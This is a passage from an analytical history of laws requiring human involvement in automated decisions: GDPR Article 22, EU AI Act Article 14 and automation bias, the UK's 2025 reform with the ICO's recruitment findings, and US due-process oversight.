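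Despite the lack of cases, the rule may have led some organisations to keep a person in the process, and those decisions would never have reached a court. But when lawmakers renewed the rule in 2016, after two decades, they had hardly any record of whether human involvement had corrected mistakes. The changes they made, such as dropping the link to profiles and adding human intervention, can't have rested on much experience of how Article 15 worked in practice.

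The easiest way round the rule was to add a person who approved whatever the software produced. In February 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of the EU's national data protection authorities, issued guidelines on automated decisions that ruled out such token reviewers by requiring human involvement to be meaningful. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, endorsed the guidelines that year. Lazcoz and de Hert found that courts had accepted the standard but that it remained hard to define.

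The idea was older than the guidelines. The commission of 1975 had wanted a person to exercise real judgement before deciding. In 2014 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, published a study of digital technology and fundamental rights. According to a written question to the government published by the Assemblée nationale, the study recommended confirming that human intervention must be real and not merely formal. The Working Party may have known of these French texts, but it could just as well have reached the same point independently, because anyone enforcing a ban on "solely" automated decisions soon has to decide whether approving a result without reviewing it counts as human involvement.

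Lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22 was a prohibition or a right. A prohibition means that a company must fit one of the exceptions before it automates a decision, and can be fined even if nobody complains, whereas a right lets the company automate until someone objects. The French law was clearly a prohibition, and the doubt arose when the Commission recast the ban as a right in 1990. Thouvenin and colleagues argued that Article 22 was a right, though they acknowledged that most scholars, along with one Austrian and two Dutch courts, favoured reading it as a prohibition.

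The Court of Justice settled the question in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, and that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. A bank can't avoid the rule simply by having an employee act on the score. The ruling is much closer to the Commission's 1992 concern, but it came from judges, 28 years after the directive.

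Before that, in 2021, the Italian data protection authority had fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million for several violations, including a lack of the required safeguards in the software that managed its riders. Article 22 has therefore had more effect than its predecessor, although the effect came slowly. The EU has still not adopted the proposed changes to the article, so the court's interpretation stands.

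### Copies outside the EU

Many countries outside the EU now have a version of the rule, and the wording often shows which European text their drafters used. Djeffal reprints several of these versions.

Senegal's law of 2008 and Morocco's of 2009 are almost identical. Both start with the stricter French rule for courts, then bar other decisions that have legal effects and rest solely on a profile. They make an exception for contracts if the person has had a chance to comment, and this exception comes from the directive. The most likely model for both laws is the French act after France amended it to comply with the directive.

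Uruguay's law of 2008 also contains both traditions. Its first paragraph repeats the directive's examples of what software might evaluate, among them performance at work, credit and reliability. The second lets people challenge administrative or private decisions based only on processing that defines their characteristics or personality, the French formula of 1978. The drafters either combined the two or used a text that already had. They also added a right to learn the criteria and the program behind the decision, which Djeffal considers a clear step beyond the GDPR.

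Access to European data is one possible motive. EU law lets companies send personal data freely to a country outside the EU if the Commission has issued an adequacy decision, a finding that the country protects such data well enough. A country that hopes to attract call centres or data processing from Europe therefore has a commercial reason to make its law resemble EU law. Political scientists would call this competition, and a country could do it without believing that human involvement improves decisions.

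The texts only partly support this. The hope of an adequacy decision could explain why Senegal and Morocco adopted the directive's exceptions, but it can't easily explain their stricter rule for courts, which the directive never contained. Legal ties to France better explain that rule, so emulation probably played a part. In Djeffal's comparison of non-EU countries, the data protection laws of Mexico, Montenegro and Tunisia had no limit on solely automated decisions, while those of Albania, Andorra and Armenia had one that was identical or very close to the directive's. To establish the motive, a researcher would need the parliamentary debates in each country, or evidence that the Commission had asked for this particular clause.

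Such evidence may not exist, because the clause was usually one article in a long data protection law. A parliament that wanted the law, for trade or to modernise its privacy rules, could adopt the limit on automated decisions without its members having any view on whether a person should make the final decision. The United Kingdom similarly kept the rule as part of the EU law it retained after leaving the EU, and did not replace it until 2025.

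The Council of Europe did not adopt its own version until 2018, when it modernised Convention 108. The new text gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This is looser than Article 22. Both use the word "solely", but the convention makes the person's chance to be heard part of the right itself and doesn't mention human intervention. When Djeffal wrote in 2020, the modernised convention did not yet bind any country, though many of its members already had the rule from the EU.

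## The EU AI Act's oversight article and the expert principles behind it

Article 14 of the AI Act is much newer than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The Commission acknowledged that the article's content came from ethics guidelines dated April 2019. The reasons anyone expected human oversight to work are much harder to find.

### Two expert texts from the spring of 2019

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 academics, company representatives and campaigners, which wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. Six weeks later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first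 standard on AI agreed between governments.

The EU guidelines list seven requirements, and "human agency and oversight" comes first. Under agency, they repeat the GDPR's limit on solely automated decisions and call it key to the user's autonomy, so the French idea of 1978 is part of Article 14's ancestry too. Under oversight, they describe three arrangements:

- With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. The guidelines add that this is often neither possible nor desirable.
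- With a human on the loop, a person can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in operation.
- With a human in command, a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social effects, and decides when to use it, if at all.

A lender could therefore let staff step in on each loan application, have them monitor the software's overall performance, or let managers decide whether to use software to assess loans at all. The guidelines call for more testing and stricter governance where people can oversee a system less. This treats oversight and testing as partial substitutes, which makes sense only if overseers catch some of the errors that testing would otherwise have to catch. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, found no discussion in the guidelines of whether overseers can catch such errors or when they should intervene.

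The OECD text is far less detailed. Under it, those who build or run AI systems should adopt safeguards, "such as capacity for human determination", that suit the context. The clause doesn't mention oversight or intervention, or specify what the human should determine. Under another principle, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome, but the principle doesn't require that a person hear the challenge.

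The groups that drafted the two texts were in contact. The OECD's own group of more than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to OECD background material (2024). The EU group published its draft in the middle of that period. Robert Kroplewski, who represented Poland's digital minister, and Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute Inria are listed as participants in the OECD group and also served on the EU group. Boujemaa was vice-chair of the EU group until 1 February 2019 and helped run an OECD subgroup on the life cycle of AI systems. Two Commission officials also took part in the OECD group.

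The OECD group could therefore easily have borrowed the EU draft's language on oversight, but its final text didn't use it. The shared members may have carried over the general idea without the wording. The list also includes an official from Britain's Office for Artificial Intelligence and three American officials, so the OECD principles may be a common source for later rules in both countries. But "human determination" is so vague a phrase that the drafters of those rules would still have had to decide most of what oversight required.

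The wording converged five years later, when the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", the title of the EU group's first requirement. It also tied this safeguard to the risk that people will misuse a system or use it in ways its makers did not intend. When it announced the revision, the OECD (2024) cited the arrival of general-purpose and generative AI and concerns about privacy, intellectual property, safety and the reliability of information, but it did not mention new findings about human overseers. By then the EU was among the principles' 47 adherents, and the European Parliament had approved the AI Act. The OECD also influenced the EU, since it reports that the EU and the United States use its definition of an AI system.

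### How common the principle was

By 2019 dozens of governments, companies and campaign groups had published principles for AI, and two teams of researchers counted the themes they shared. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) found human control of technology in 69% of 36 prominent documents. That tied for last among its eight themes, while fairness appeared in every document. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) identified 11 principles in 84 documents, but human control was not one of them. The nearest principle, freedom and autonomy, appeared in 34 documents, compared with 73 for transparency.

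Human control was therefore either a majority view or too minor to have its own heading, depending on the categories. The 69% also overstates the number of independent opinions, a small-scale case of Galton's problem. Fjeld and colleagues counted the EU guidelines, the OECD principles and the principles of the G20 group of large economies as three documents, although the G20 had taken its principles from the OECD. Even if 36 groups had endorsed human control independently, their agreement would only have shown that the idea appealed to people who write principles, because listing a principle doesn't test it.

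### From guidelines to a legal duty

The Commission adopted the expert group's recommendations on oversight almost at once. Koulu found that the Commission's policy statement of April 2019 repeated them almost word for word. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of February 2020, which set out options for a law, reused their opening sentence, including the grammatical error "helps ensuring".

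The white paper also gave four examples of oversight. A person might have to approve a result before it took effect, as with a refusal of social security benefits. A credit card refusal might take effect immediately, with human review available afterwards. Someone might monitor a driverless car and be able to stop it. Or the designers might build in limits, so that the car stopped by itself in poor visibility. The white paper did not compare how well these very different duties work.

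In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would guarantee full human oversight of high-risk AI at any time. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Article 14 of that draft was closest to the white paper's third example, monitoring with the power to intervene. It required prior human approval only for remote biometric identification, and it gave applicants rejected by the software no right to human review.

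In the explanatory memorandum giving its reasons for the proposal, the Commission said the requirements for high-risk systems were "derived from the Ethics Guidelines", which more than 350 organisations had piloted, and that careful companies already met them. It added that the requirements were largely consistent with other international principles, which would keep the EU's rules compatible with those of its trading partners. Because the Commission named the source, we don't have to infer a common source for Article 14 from similar wording. The remark about trading partners suggests that competition also played a modest role.

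### Article 14 clause by clause

Most of the 2021 draft survived three years of negotiation.

| Provision | Commission draft, 2021 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight measures, 14(3) | The provider builds them in, or identifies them for the organisation using the system | The same, but they must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use |
| Understanding the system, 14(4)(a) | Overseers can "fully understand" its capacities and limitations | They can "properly understand" the relevant ones |
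| Automation bias, 14(4)(b) | They can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Same in substance |
| Interpreting the output, 14(4)(c) | They can interpret it correctly | Same in substance |
| Rejecting the output, 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Same in substance |
| Stopping the system, 14(4)(e) | They can intervene or use a stop button or similar procedure | The same, but the system must come to a halt in a safe state |
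| Remote biometric identification, 14(5) | At least two people verify and confirm a match | They do so separately and have the necessary competence, training and authority; some public bodies can be exempt |
| Staffing, now 26(2) | The organisation using the system decides how to organise oversight | It must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

The article's first paragraph sets out the basic duty to design systems, including their interfaces, for effective oversight. The second directs that oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore partly meant to catch errors that remain after work on data quality, accuracy and testing. This makes the overseer's job harder, since those errors are probably the less obvious ones.

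Under the third paragraph, providers can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. A company that sells loan-scoring software might build in a warning for unusual applicant data and tell the lender to have a second employee review those cases.

The fourth paragraph lists the five abilities. Suppose a loan officer uses software that was trained mainly on data from salaried people and is unreliable for the self-employed. The officer needs to know this (a) and to remember that it is easy to trust a precise-looking score too much (b). The officer must also be able to tell what a low score means (c), set it aside for a particular applicant (d), and halt the software if it starts rejecting every self-employed applicant (e). The provider has to make all this possible "as appropriate and proportionate", a phrase that leaves a lot to judgement.

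The change from "fully" to "properly" understanding makes the duty more realistic, because even the engineers who build a complex system may not fully understand it. Negotiators may have made the change because they accepted this technical limit or because companies objected to a standard they could never meet, and the wording alone doesn't show which.

The fifth paragraph contains the two-person check for remote biometric identification. If, for example, each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one false match in 25. But if both see the same 98% confidence score and trust it for the same reason, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check adds much less. The word "separately", which was not in the draft, helps because it stops one checker from simply agreeing with the other, though both can still agree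 with the machine. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, justify the double check by the serious consequences of a wrong match. They cite no evidence that pairs of people catch wrong matches, and they allow the system's automatic logs to serve as the record of the two verifications.

### The Commission's evidence

The explanatory memorandum claims that human oversight, together with testing and risk management, will protect people's rights by "minimising the risk of erroneous or biased AI-assisted decisions" in fields such as employment and policing. An experiment could test this by comparing the decisions of software alone with those of software plus an overseer.

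Drawing on its impact assessment, the Commission estimated that organisations using a high-risk system would spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight. Complying with the requirements would cost the supplier of an average system, worth €170,000, about €6,000 to €7,000. The impact assessment also estimated, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. These figures were useful for deciding whether businesses could afford the rule, but they don't measure how many wrongful refusals an overseer would prevent.

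The expert group's guidelines came with a list of questions for developers to ask about their own systems, which organisations piloted. This pilot is the closest thing to a trial in the Commission's account. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) is the revised list, which the group completed after over 350 stakeholders had taken part. Such a pilot can show whether developers understand the questions and find them practical, but not whether overseers notice mistakes.

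The impact assessment also lacked independence from the expert group. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, led the supporting study, whose lead author, Andrea Renda, had been a member of the group. The guidelines, the study and the proposal therefore shouldn't count as three separate judgements in favour of oversight, though such overlap is common in a small field and no sign of bad faith.

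### Automation bias becomes a legal term

The clause on automation bias is the only part of Article 14 that clearly draws on research about human behaviour. Legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier believe it is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Their paper, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, finds that the legislative history offers "minimal insight" into the reasons behind it. The term was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, whose recitals discussed bias but gave no example of this kind. The recitals of the final Act don't explain the clause.

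Laux and Ruschemeier found a fuller explanation in a text from the European Parliament. The Parliament warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, and that putting a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective. It also said experiments had shown that a system meant to support people can end up with more autonomy than its designers intended, while the people lose practice. The quoted passage doesn't identify the experiments. The Parliament's remedy was safe design together with "meaningful human oversight based on appropriate training". The Parliament may be right to respond to evidence that oversight can fail by asking for better oversight, but that evidence alone doesn't show that better oversight would succeed.

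Article 14(4)(b) also has a practical weakness, because it is addressed to the provider, who controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Psychologists have traced the bias to many causes, including tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, and whether people have to answer for the result. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the employer controls the workload and most of the working conditions. Article 26, on staffing, doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that employers should also have a duty to raise awareness wherever they control the causes. That is a plausible reading of the Act, but no court has confirmed it.

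Laux and Ruschemeier also reject the idea that a provider can comply by putting a warning in the manual, because Article 14 demands effective oversight and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour isn't effective. Yet a violation would be difficult to prove. If a loan officer approves one wrong refusal, the cause could be automation bias, carelessness or an honest mistake. Investigators would need to see many decisions, or have an expert check the time stamps for signs such as the officer spending four seconds on each file.

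They would also need to know which decisions were wrong, and this is not always clear. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example about hiring. A provider promises that its software will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. From ten women and ten men, the software picks three women and four men, a ratio of 75%, which breaks the provider's rule. But an overseer may reasonably consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. If the overseer lets the result stand, it is hard to say whether they acted from bias or judgement.

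Overseers can also trust the software too little. Those who have heard many warnings may start to reject correct results, which harms the employer and sometimes the people affected. The Act mentions only the opposite error, trusting the software too much. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this omission may reflect a choice to accept some human mistakes in order to preserve human autonomy. If so, even the most scientific clause in Article 14 is based partly on principle.

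Some systems in sensitive fields are exempt from the oversight clause. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system is not high-risk if, for instance, it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed and isn't meant to replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to a system even when it is only meant to support them. They add that, after the SCHUFA judgment, a decision can still count as solely automated under the GDPR even if the system complies with Article 14.

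### Oversight as the easy answer

The Finnish legal scholar Koulu anticipated the problem in *Human Control over Automation*, published a year before the Commission's proposal. Koulu examined three EU documents from 2018 and 2019: the Commission's AI strategy, the expert group's guidelines and the policy statement that repeated them. Koulu argued that they ignored decades of research on how people work with machines.

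In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts published a list that divided tasks between humans and machines according to what each does better. It assigned judgement and improvisation to people and speed and computation to machines. Later researchers found this division too simple. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the tasks designers can't automate, typically monitoring the system and taking over when it fails, and that people do these badly. According to Koulu, the EU documents returned to the older view, in which human and machine are separate and the human can simply take charge.

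Koulu's explanation is that oversight was convenient. A legislature can create a right to human oversight and leave engineers to add the necessary controls, which takes far less political effort than arguing about who holds power over technology and who benefits from it. Oversight also makes automated decisions look legitimate, because people expect a human to stand behind a legal decision. In its strategy, the Commission worried that Europeans would not trust AI and so would not use it, and a promise of human control addresses that worry whether or not the control works. However, the overseer may take the blame for failures caused by the system's design.

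As an account of motives, this goes further than the evidence, because Koulu interpreted the wording of the documents and did not interview their authors. A short policy text can leave out research that its authors knew well, and the guidelines did show some awareness of the problem, since their pilot questions covered whether developers had taken safeguards against overreliance on AI at work. Koulu's description of what the documents contain is better supported. They call for oversight as a protection but don't explain how a person could provide it.

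### Signs that the Commission learned from research

The 2021 proposal addresses part of this criticism, and there is a reasonable case that research shaped it. The proposal refers to "automation bias", a researchers' term that nobody would arrive at by reasoning about dignity. The clause singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, where experiments have repeatedly found the bias. The expert group had asked about overreliance in 2019 and again in its revised 2020 list, so the concern became more specific over time. Several members of the group were researchers in AI or robotics.

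The rest of the article fits this account. A legislature that believed in the Fitts picture could have required only that a human be present. Article 14 requires a suitable interface, knowledge of the system's limits and a way to interpret its output, all of which address known reasons why overseers fail. It also treats oversight as one protection among several. Even the research that Koulu relies on does not recommend removing people. Bainbridge expected substantial human involvement to continue, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without it. If people will oversee machines anyway, a law that tries to make them better at it is a sensible response to the literature.

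This is probably enough to reject the claim that the Commission merely copied a fashionable principle, because it had learned somewhere how human oversight tends to fail. But policy learning requires evidence about a rule's effects, and the Commission's published reasons do not show that this rule has the effects it wants. Evidence that people over-trust machines does not show that they stop once they are aware of the tendency. A drafter who started from research on the causes of automation bias would also have had good reason to give employers, who set the workload, an explicit duty to address it. The Commission left staffing to employers' discretion, and the negotiators who later added a staffing duty did not connect it to automation bias.

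Laux and Ruschemeier attribute the choice of the provider as the main target to the EU's tradition of product safety law, which regulates the maker of a product. The Commission took the content of the rule from the expert group and its legal form from existing law. It seems to have used the research to correct a rule it had already decided to have.

### A delay for other reasons

Lawmakers had a chance to reconsider when the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The Commission explained that the technical standards that companies would need to comply were late, and that member states had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. The amending regulation of July 2026 moved the duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

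The Commission had not proposed changing the wording of Article 14. Its reasons for the delay concerned whether companies and authorities would be ready, and it did not ask whether overseers can do what the article describes.

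## The United Kingdom's inherited rule and its 2025 reform

The United Kingdom adopted the European limit on solely automated decisions because EU membership required it. After leaving the EU, it could drop the rule, and in 2021 the government considered doing so. Instead, an Act of 2025 permits most solely automated decisions but gives the people affected a right to human intervention afterwards.

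### A plan to abolish Article 22

When the UK left the EU, it kept the GDPR as domestic law under its EU title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). In 2021 a taskforce of Conservative MPs recommended removing Article 22 of the GDPR. That September, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) included the idea in a public consultation on data protection reform. On the consultation page, *Data* (2022), DCMS described its aim as a "pro-growth and innovation-friendly" regime that would use the UK's new freedom outside the EU.

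In its reply, the civil liberties group Statewatch quoted the department's question, which was whether the law should allow solely automated decisions wherever an organisation had an ordinary lawful ground for using the data. In the second half of the question, which the campaigners at Open Rights Group quoted, the department acknowledged that removing Article 22 would also remove its safeguards, and asked which ones should exist instead. The case for reform was largely economic. According to the Open Data Institute, a data policy non-profit, the department published an analysis of its proposals' expected effects, particularly on businesses.

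The lawyers Kowalski and Halford (2022) reported that the consultation as a whole drew almost 3,000 responses. In June 2022 the government announced that it would keep a version of Article 22. According to the Law Gazette, the government conceded that the vast majority of respondents opposed removing the article and saw human review of important decisions as a key safeguard. Some had also argued that removing it would damage the UK's reputation as a trustworthy place for automated decisions.

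The government consulted on whether to keep the rule, and dropped the idea of removing it after seeing the responses. These opinions showed that human review was popular among people who answer consultations on data protection, but not how often a reviewer corrects a wrong decision.

A Conservative bill to rewrite the article lapsed at the 2024 election. The new Labour government included much the same text in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June 2025. The Act's rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. The lawyer Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply to earlier decisions.

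### From prohibition to permission

The Act replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D.

| | Article 22, before 5 February 2026 | Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Prohibited, except for a contract, under a law or with explicit consent | Permitted on almost any lawful ground |
| The same decisions using sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | Additional restrictions | Prohibited without explicit consent, unless there is a substantial public interest and a contract or law requires or allows the decision |
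| Meaning of "solely" | Left to regulators and courts | "No meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" |
| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to comment, a way to contest the decision | The same three, plus information about the decision |

Under the old law, an employer that wanted software to reject job applicants had to fit one of the three exceptions. It can now rely on its "legitimate interests", a general ground that requires it to weigh its own purpose against the effect on applicants. No employee has to review a rejection unless the applicant objects, but every rejected applicant must be able to find out about the decision, comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

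The UK has therefore dropped most of its limit on solely automated decisions and now relies on review on request. This is a substantial policy change, even though "human intervention" appears in both versions of the rule. The government called the result a "more permissive framework" in a passage quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*.

Parliament made similar changes to the police rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, but the police can withhold all four safeguards when, for example, telling a suspect about a decision would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if nobody asks. This makes sense because a suspect who doesn't know about a decision can't contest it.

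### A regulators' phrase becomes law

The requirement that human involvement be meaningful comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2018. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was one of those authorities at the time, and it kept applying the test after the UK left the EU. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's 2026 report on recruitment, describes Article 22A as Parliament's clarification of what the ICO's guidance had long required. The UK has therefore put the European regulators' test into statute before the EU, whose Article 22 still doesn't mention meaningful human involvement.

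Parliament left "meaningful" almost undefined. Article 22A requires only that anyone applying the test consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22D lets ministers decide, with the approval of both Houses, that certain kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to require more of reviewers or to accept a quick glance as sufficient.

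For now the detail comes from the ICO, which asks whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it is applied, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the ICO adds in its draft guidance of March 2026 that reviewers should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as such influence, because the designers finish their work before anyone has submitted an application.

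An organisation with meaningful human involvement in its decisions does not have to provide the safeguards in Article 22C. If it wrongly judges its reviewers' involvement to be meaningful, it can now turn people down without real human judgement and without offering them a human review afterwards.

### What employers were doing

The ICO found this problem when it looked at hiring. Throughout 2025 it contacted 37 employers that seemed likely to use automated recruitment tools, according to the ICO's *Introduction* to the report. It chose them through web searches, case studies on software suppliers' websites and the employers' privacy notices. It held 16 video meetings and 21 email exchanges, read internal documents and watched some demonstrations.

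Most of the employers thought they were outside the rules because a hiring manager made the final choice. The ICO concluded that 16 of them were probably making solely automated decisions.

In one of the ICO's case studies, software labels each applicant red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The decisions about the reds therefore lack the meaningful human involvement that the greens received, although the same manager clicked the button for both. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to read low scorers' answers.

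The volume of applications explains much of this. One company in the ICO's *Key findings* receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending two minutes on each would take 333 hours, or about nine working weeks. Employers buy the software to avoid that work. The ICO noticed the tension between efficiency and human involvement most when employers were rejecting people.

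Because these employers thought the rules did not apply to them, they had not provided the required safeguards, though many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision. All 16 agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations. They can either give every applicant meaningful human attention or accept that their decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards.

The ICO sought out employers that used these tools, so 16 out of 37 does not estimate how common the practice is. Participation was also voluntary, according to the report's summary, *Recruitment rewired*, and employers with more to hide may have disclosed less. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely, so the practice is probably not rare.

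The larger gap is that the ICO studied processes, not outcomes. It did not check whether applicants had been wrongly rejected, or whether a manager who read all 10,000 files would have chosen better people. Its findings are good evidence that human involvement often disappears when workloads are heavy, but not of how much is lost as a result.

### The impact assessment

The ICO published a draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), with its draft guidance. The assessment's main figures on oversight come from a government survey of organisations that use AI. Of those organisations, 84% said they checked the output, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight.

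These figures are self-reported, and the recruitment work gives a reason to distrust them. The employers whose managers glanced at red scores would presumably also have said that they checked the output. The survey also covers AI in general, much of which makes no significant decisions about people.

Official figures on solely automated decisions have a similar weakness. Only 1% of UK businesses, and 10% of large ones, reported using them in 2024, but the ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as decision support. In financial services, the assessment reports that 55% of AI applications involve automated decision-making and only 2% of those uses are fully autonomous. The two figures can't both be true under the legal definition, so the 55% must use a broader one.

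The assessment also relies on public opinion. In a government survey, 91% of adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human involvement. The ICO also commissioned Revealing Reality (2025), a research agency, to run focus groups with 33 job seekers. Participants had a limited understanding of automated decisions and often assumed that either a human decided or the process was fully automated. People who think this way might be reassured by any human involvement, even if the person only glances at the cases marked red.

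The economic evidence is thin. In its assessment of the bill, the government estimated that businesses would save £4.7 million a year on legal advice. If the saving went entirely to the 44,000 businesses the ICO thinks use automated decisions, each would save about £107 a year, slightly less than the £111 the ICO expects an organisation to spend reading the new guidance once. The ICO lists the £4.7 million among the benefits of its guidance, although a footnote attributes the saving to the Act.

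None of these numbers measures how well reviewers detect mistakes. The ICO considered a more ambitious option, under which it would have set out degrees of human involvement, specified which ones were meaningful, and commissioned a review of technical and organisational measures that could help companies comply. It rated this option green on four of its five criteria, including risk, and red on deliverability, because the work would take longer and might overburden both the ICO and small organisations. The ICO chose the less demanding option as an interim solution. That choice is defensible for a regulator with a new law to explain, but it postponed the work most likely to show what good human involvement looks like.

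The guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's publication schedule lists the final version for winter 2026. The regulator, which became the Information Commission on 30 September, still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated 13 November. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow. The regulator is still gathering material for the code, and in October it asked companies how they handle data protection when AI agents act for people (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

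### The AI principles of 2023

Between the consultation and the Act, the government published a separate set of five principles for AI in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. They were safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government asked existing regulators to apply them, but they had no statutory force.

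The white paper places oversight under its accountability and governance principle, where it means oversight by the organisation. A bank could meet this principle with a responsible executive, clear lines of accountability and regular audits, without anyone reviewing an individual loan refusal. The contestability principle, under which people should be able to contest a harmful decision where appropriate, comes closer to human review but does not require a human to hear the challenge. The white paper built on the OECD principles of 2019, which do not require human review of individual decisions either.

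When British officials wrote principles largely from scratch, they did not include a duty to involve a person in individual decisions. This suggests that the duty in Article 22C owes a good deal to the text they inherited. The evidence is weak, however, because the principles were deliberately general and the officials knew that data protection law already covered the point.

### Judgment, adequacy or habit

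The five questions for telling learning from copying point fairly consistently away from learning here. The reasons on record are growth, legal costs, public concern and the replies to a consultation. Research on how people supervise machines was available. The European Commission had included automation bias in its draft AI Act five months before the UK consultation opened, but Article 22A does not mention it.

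The wording suggests that the UK inherited the rule from the EU. Article 22C copies the right to "obtain human intervention on the part of the controller" word for word from the EU text, and the test for "solely" comes from the 2018 guidelines. No new finding about human reviewers prompted the 2025 change. The ICO published its recruitment findings after the new articles were in force, so it will have to apply any lessons from them through the guidance and the code.

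The UK still exercised some fresh judgment. A government acting only from habit would not have asked whether to abolish the rule. The UK also considered the EU's prohibition on letting software decide alone and chose to lift its own version, so it was not simply copying the EU.

Another possible reason for keeping human review is the EU's adequacy decision on data transfers to the UK. The Commission first granted it in 2021 for four years, so the UK drafted its reform knowing the decision would be reviewed. JD Supra's *Data*, on the 2021 proposals, warned that losing adequacy could cost businesses more than lighter rules would save them. The respondents who worried about the UK's reputation may also have been thinking of adequacy.

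The minister Julia Lopez was less concerned. In *2022 Statement on the Data Consultation*, she told Parliament that adequacy does not require a country to have the same rules and that the reforms would be compatible with it. Events have supported her view. The Commission renewed the UK's adequacy decision in December 2025, after Parliament had changed the rule on automated decisions and loosened the rules on reusing data. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls these two changes the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. Japan has also had an adequacy decision since 2019, without any general rule on automated decisions.

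The wish to keep adequacy therefore probably discouraged the UK from abolishing the rule outright, without determining what replaced it. The public reasons for keeping human review were that respondents valued it and that removing it would look bad, and the wording came from habit. A researcher counting jurisdictions that support human oversight could fairly say that the UK reconsidered the rule. But the UK's support is not independent evidence that human review works, because neither the government nor the regulator tested whether it does.

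## Oversight rules for US federal agencies under two administrations

US federal agencies get their oversight duties from executive orders and memos rather than from EU rules. The memos come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how agencies are run, and a new president can replace both the orders and the memos. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI. In April OMB replaced the memo that had followed from that order, but kept a duty of human oversight for the uses with the most serious consequences. An administration has little reason to defer to a predecessor it opposes, so if it examined the rule and kept it anyway, that would be better evidence for the rule than adoption by a sympathetic government.

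### The right to a hearing

The US Constitution forbids governments to deprive people of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing with an impartial decision-maker before ending their payments. France passed its law on automated decisions eight years later.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court explained how to decide which procedures due process requires. Judges weigh the person's interest against the government's, including the cost of extra procedure. They also consider how likely the existing procedure is to produce mistakes and how much an extra safeguard would probably help. Suppose software wrongly ends benefits for 50 people out of 1,000. Human review that restores benefits to 40 of them is a valuable safeguard, unlike review that restores benefits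 to only two because reviewers nearly always agree with the software. Under the test, the usefulness of human review is therefore partly a question of fact, although judges usually have to estimate the answer.

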